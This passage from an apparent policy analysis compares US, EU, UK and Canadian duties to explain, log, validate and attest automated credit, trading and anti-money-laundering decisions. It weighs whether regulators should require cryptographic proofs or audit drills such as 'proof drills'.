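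The Court ruled on what the explanation must contain in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The agency might instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues proposed. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

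Two newer European laws add to these rights. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people adversely affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not provide such a right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers request an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. A declined borrower may find the directive and the GDPR more useful than Article 86.

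Firms have to give far fewer reasons for trades and closed alerts. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, a firm that advises a retail client must explain in writing how its advice suits the client. A firm that trades for itself has to explain its orders only if a supervisor asks. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, confirmed in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. A language model could therefore close the alert about the restaurant's cash deposits without recording a reason. From July 2027, by contrast, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will require a bank to keep a record of its assessment of a suspicion, including the facts it considered, whether or not it files a report.

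### Records of orders and algorithms

Trading firms have the most detailed record-keeping duties. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, an EU technical standard for transaction reporting, an investment firm must report which person or algorithm made the investment decision behind a trade. The firm gives each algorithm its own code and has to use it consistently. Another standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires the firm to record each material change to its trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency traders must also keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years.

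The same standard requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, and to do so in real time when that information is supplied in real time. Reconciliation gives unusually good evidence that the logs are complete, although it misses runs that led to no order.

In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, such as the terms and time of each order, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form the broker must keep them. Brokers must keep many order records for three years. An electronic system must either prevent records from being overwritten or erased, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion so that the original can be recreated. Neither rule expressly lists an agent's prompts, tool responses or model version. Some prompts might count as business communications, which brokers must keep,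 but this is open to dispute.

The market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires a broker to set limits in advance, block orders that exceed them, and keep these safeguards under its direct and exclusive control. The broker's chief executive must certify them every year. The rule applies whether a person, a simple program or a language model proposed the order, so it covers agents without amendment.

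The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, comes closer to describing an execution record. In its 2026 oversight report, it mentions firms logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version ran and when. It warns that an AI agent's many steps can be hard to trace, and suggests that firms track agents' actions and decisions. These suggestions help firms comply with existing rules, but a broker that ignores them does not automatically break a rule.

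### Records of credit decisions

Regulation B requires an American lender to keep the application, the other recorded information it used to evaluate the applicant, and the statement of reasons for 25 months after it announces a consumer credit decision. For business credit, the period is generally 12 months. The lender does not have to keep the model. If a consumer complains after a year, the lender should still have the income and debt figures and the statement of reasons, but it may be unable to recalculate the score if the model has been refreshed, as Han's was.

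The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the company that provides the system and the lender that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A bank subject to EU rules on internal governance keeps its logs with the documentation those rules require, which may mean keeping them longer.

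Article 12 does not specify what a credit scoring log must contain, although the Act lists minimum fields for certain biometric identification systems, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A credit scoring log could therefore record that version 12 ran at 10:02 without storing the applicant's income or the model's weights. The log has to help people monitor the system and identify risks, and a lender could argue that it does so even if an auditor can't use it to reproduce a refusal.

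These duties do not yet apply. The amending law, the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. For AI built into certain regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the logging duties, but it depends on the same list, so lawyers may disagree about whether applicants can already use it. Under the Act's transitional rule, systems already in use are generally exempt from the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes their design, so many existing scoring models could remain exempt from the logging duties for years.

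The credit scoring entry explicitly excludes fraud detection. The list covers assessments of people, so it leaves out most scores for companies. Ordinary trading systems are not on it, and a bank's own triage of money-laundering alerts generally isn't either. Articles 12, 19 and 26 would therefore usually apply only to the loan, not to the order or the alert.

Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers a wider range of systems. Its technical standards require financial firms to protect their logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access. This helps a bank defend its records against an intruder or a rogue employee, but doesn't stop the bank itself from writing a false record.

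### Validation

For 15 years, American banks tested their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces. The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

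The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice for most of a model's life. Banks should normally test a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. An effective model inventory contains enough information to understand each model's risks. The guidance also covers models from outside suppliers, who may withhold their code and data. It does not mention logs of individual decisions, so a bank could follow all of it and still be unable to reconstruct a particular refusal.

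The guidance also has little legal force. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against breaches of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. If a lender uses a tree model to calculate a score and a language model to write the letter, the guidance covers the score but not the letter. Banks are supposed to use their own governance practices to determine controls for the excluded systems. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of these concerns themselves.

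The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), which introduces a framework for its examiners. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and that examiners should focus more on a system's potential consequences than on its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

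The framework includes an illustrative scoring method with seven factors. One is explainability, which the Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties such as adverse action notices. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that testing a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier changes the model.

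The OCC also considers whether human reviewers exercise real oversight. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, reviewers may need enough information, time and authority to reject an action. A high volume of approvals can undermine their oversight, so an examiner could reasonably question an officer who approves forty closures an hour.

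National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. The earlier National Law Review article advises banks to preserve inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes, which make up most of an execution record. That list is a law firm's advice. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

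Non-bank lenders usually answer to state regulators. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* describes a framework that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released in September 2026. The framework includes questions about AI inventories and extra material on suppliers and consumer protection for non-banks. It adds no legal duties, and each state decides how much of it to use.

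Examiners can ask for more than the guidance contains. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, cites unnamed sources who say the three federal agencies are asking banks whether they can clearly track and audit agents' decisions. A bank that can't answer may feel pressure to improve its records, even though no rule specifies which records to keep.

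Britain and Canada define models more broadly than the American guidance does. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate capital. SS1/23 covers how banks identify, govern, develop and independently validate models, and how they limit the risks. Its definition of a model allows for outputs that are not numbers, so a language model that closes alerts could well qualify. Canada's Guideline E-23 applies from 1 May 2027 to all federally regulated financial institutions and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. The same alert system could therefore fall outside the American guidance but under the Canadian guideline, and probably under SS1/23 too.

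International bodies can only advise. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, warns that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. This is sensible for testing a model as a whole, but better average performance does not give a declined applicant the specific reasons that Regulation B requires. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a supervisory toolkit on AI in 2026, but firms have no duty to follow it unless a national regulator makes its advice a rule.

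### The duties and the six conditions

| Condition | Closest duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | EU firms report a code for the algorithm behind a trade | The firm assigns the code, and nobody has to prove which software ran |
| Inputs | American lenders keep the information they used for 25 months | Proof that the information was correct |
| Execution | The AI Act requires automatic logs of credit scoring from December 2027 | A list of what the log must contain |
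| Completeness | EU trading firms reconcile their logs with exchanges' records | Runs that led to no order, and most credit decisions and alerts |
| Authority | American brokers block orders that exceed set limits | Limits on most decisions outside trading |
| Fitness | SS1/23 and, from 2027, E-23 call for validation | Binding American rules for testing language models |

The duties to give reasons fall under more than one category in this table. To be confident of meeting them, a lender needs evidence of the model's identity, inputs and execution, because a reason based on the wrong model or the wrong file is false. Regulation B and the GDPR do not specify that evidence, so a lender that gives true reasons complies even if it cannot prove them, at least until someone challenges it.

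### Attestation and records the firm keeps

None of these texts requires a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation of an AI decision. Rule 17a-4 comes closest with its trail of changes. A broker could use a hash chain as part of that trail, but could also use an ordinary database run by its own staff. The broker must also have a senior officer or an outside party promise regulators access to its electronic records, which helps regulators obtain the records but does not show that they are genuine.

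Recital 133 of the AI Act mentions cryptographic methods as one way to establish where AI-generated content came from. The recital supports the duty to mark synthetic content such as text and images, and does not apply to how a bank must prove a credit score.

Some duties do place evidence outside the firm. An EU investment firm generally has to send its transaction report by the end of the next working day, and it can't later change the supervisor's copy without being noticed. The report therefore binds the firm to its claim about which algorithm made the decision, much as a commitment would, although the claim may have been false when the firm made it. A declined applicant has a copy of the letter, so the lender can't change the stated reasons unnoticed. There may be no records of a closed alert outside the firm.

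Attestation can still help a firm comply. A bank could use hardware receipts to show an examiner which model its provider ran, or a zero-knowledge proof to satisfy a court without handing over the model's weights. But a court might want to see the model in a dispute over trade secrets, and no legal or supervisory text guarantees that courts or supervisors will accept a valid proof in place of records.

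### Whether the law should prescribe a technique

Rule 17a-4 shows what can go wrong when regulators choose the technology. From 1997, the SEC required brokers that stored records electronically to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. This suited optical discs, but many brokers later had to run separate archives almost solely for compliance. In 2022, the SEC let brokers keep a complete trail of changes instead. A rule today that required a particular chip or proof system could become outdated faster, because proof systems are improving quickly.

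American bank supervisors generally prefer to let banks choose their own verification techniques. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, in line with its long-standing neutrality between technologies. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC, in a request for comments on its technology examinations, similarly suggests that banks may need flexibility to test new tools. A rule that forced a small lender using logistic regression to buy attested hardware would waste the lender's money. Prescribing a technique could also encourage false confidence, because an attestation can be valid even when an applicant's income figure is wrong.

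One argument for prescribing a method is that a firm holding the only record of a bad decision has a reason to keep that record poor. Under an open standard, it can choose the weakest method that examiners will accept. Applicants can't bargain for better evidence, and banks often can't either when they buy a model from a large provider. If supervisors required receipts for certain decisions, providers would have to offer them to every bank, and no bank would lose business by being the first to insist on them.

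XSOC Corp, a cryptography company, argues in its comments on the FSB's sound practices that cryptographic controls already exist, work in production and are materially more effective. The company would presumably benefit from a rule requiring them, and benchmarks for language models only partly support its claim. It makes a stronger point when it notes that the FSB's draft refers firms to the American model guidance, which excludes the generative and agentic systems that worry supervisors most.

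A supervisor could instead specify the result firms must achieve. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes that organisations regularly try to reconstruct one recent case from timestamped records and approvals, within a set time and in a form an independent reviewer can follow. A lender could pass the drill using stored weights, an attested server or a zero-knowledge proof. The drill would quickly show if a bank had kept its policies but lost the old model.

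In such a test, the supervisor should choose the case at random from a list that someone has compared with outside records, because a bank that chooses its own case can pick one with a perfect file. A forged record can also pass if it is consistent. For decisions with serious consequences, the supervisor could therefore require the firm to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records with an outsider. This would prescribe a little cryptography, but the firm could do it for any model at very low cost, without any particular chip or proof system.
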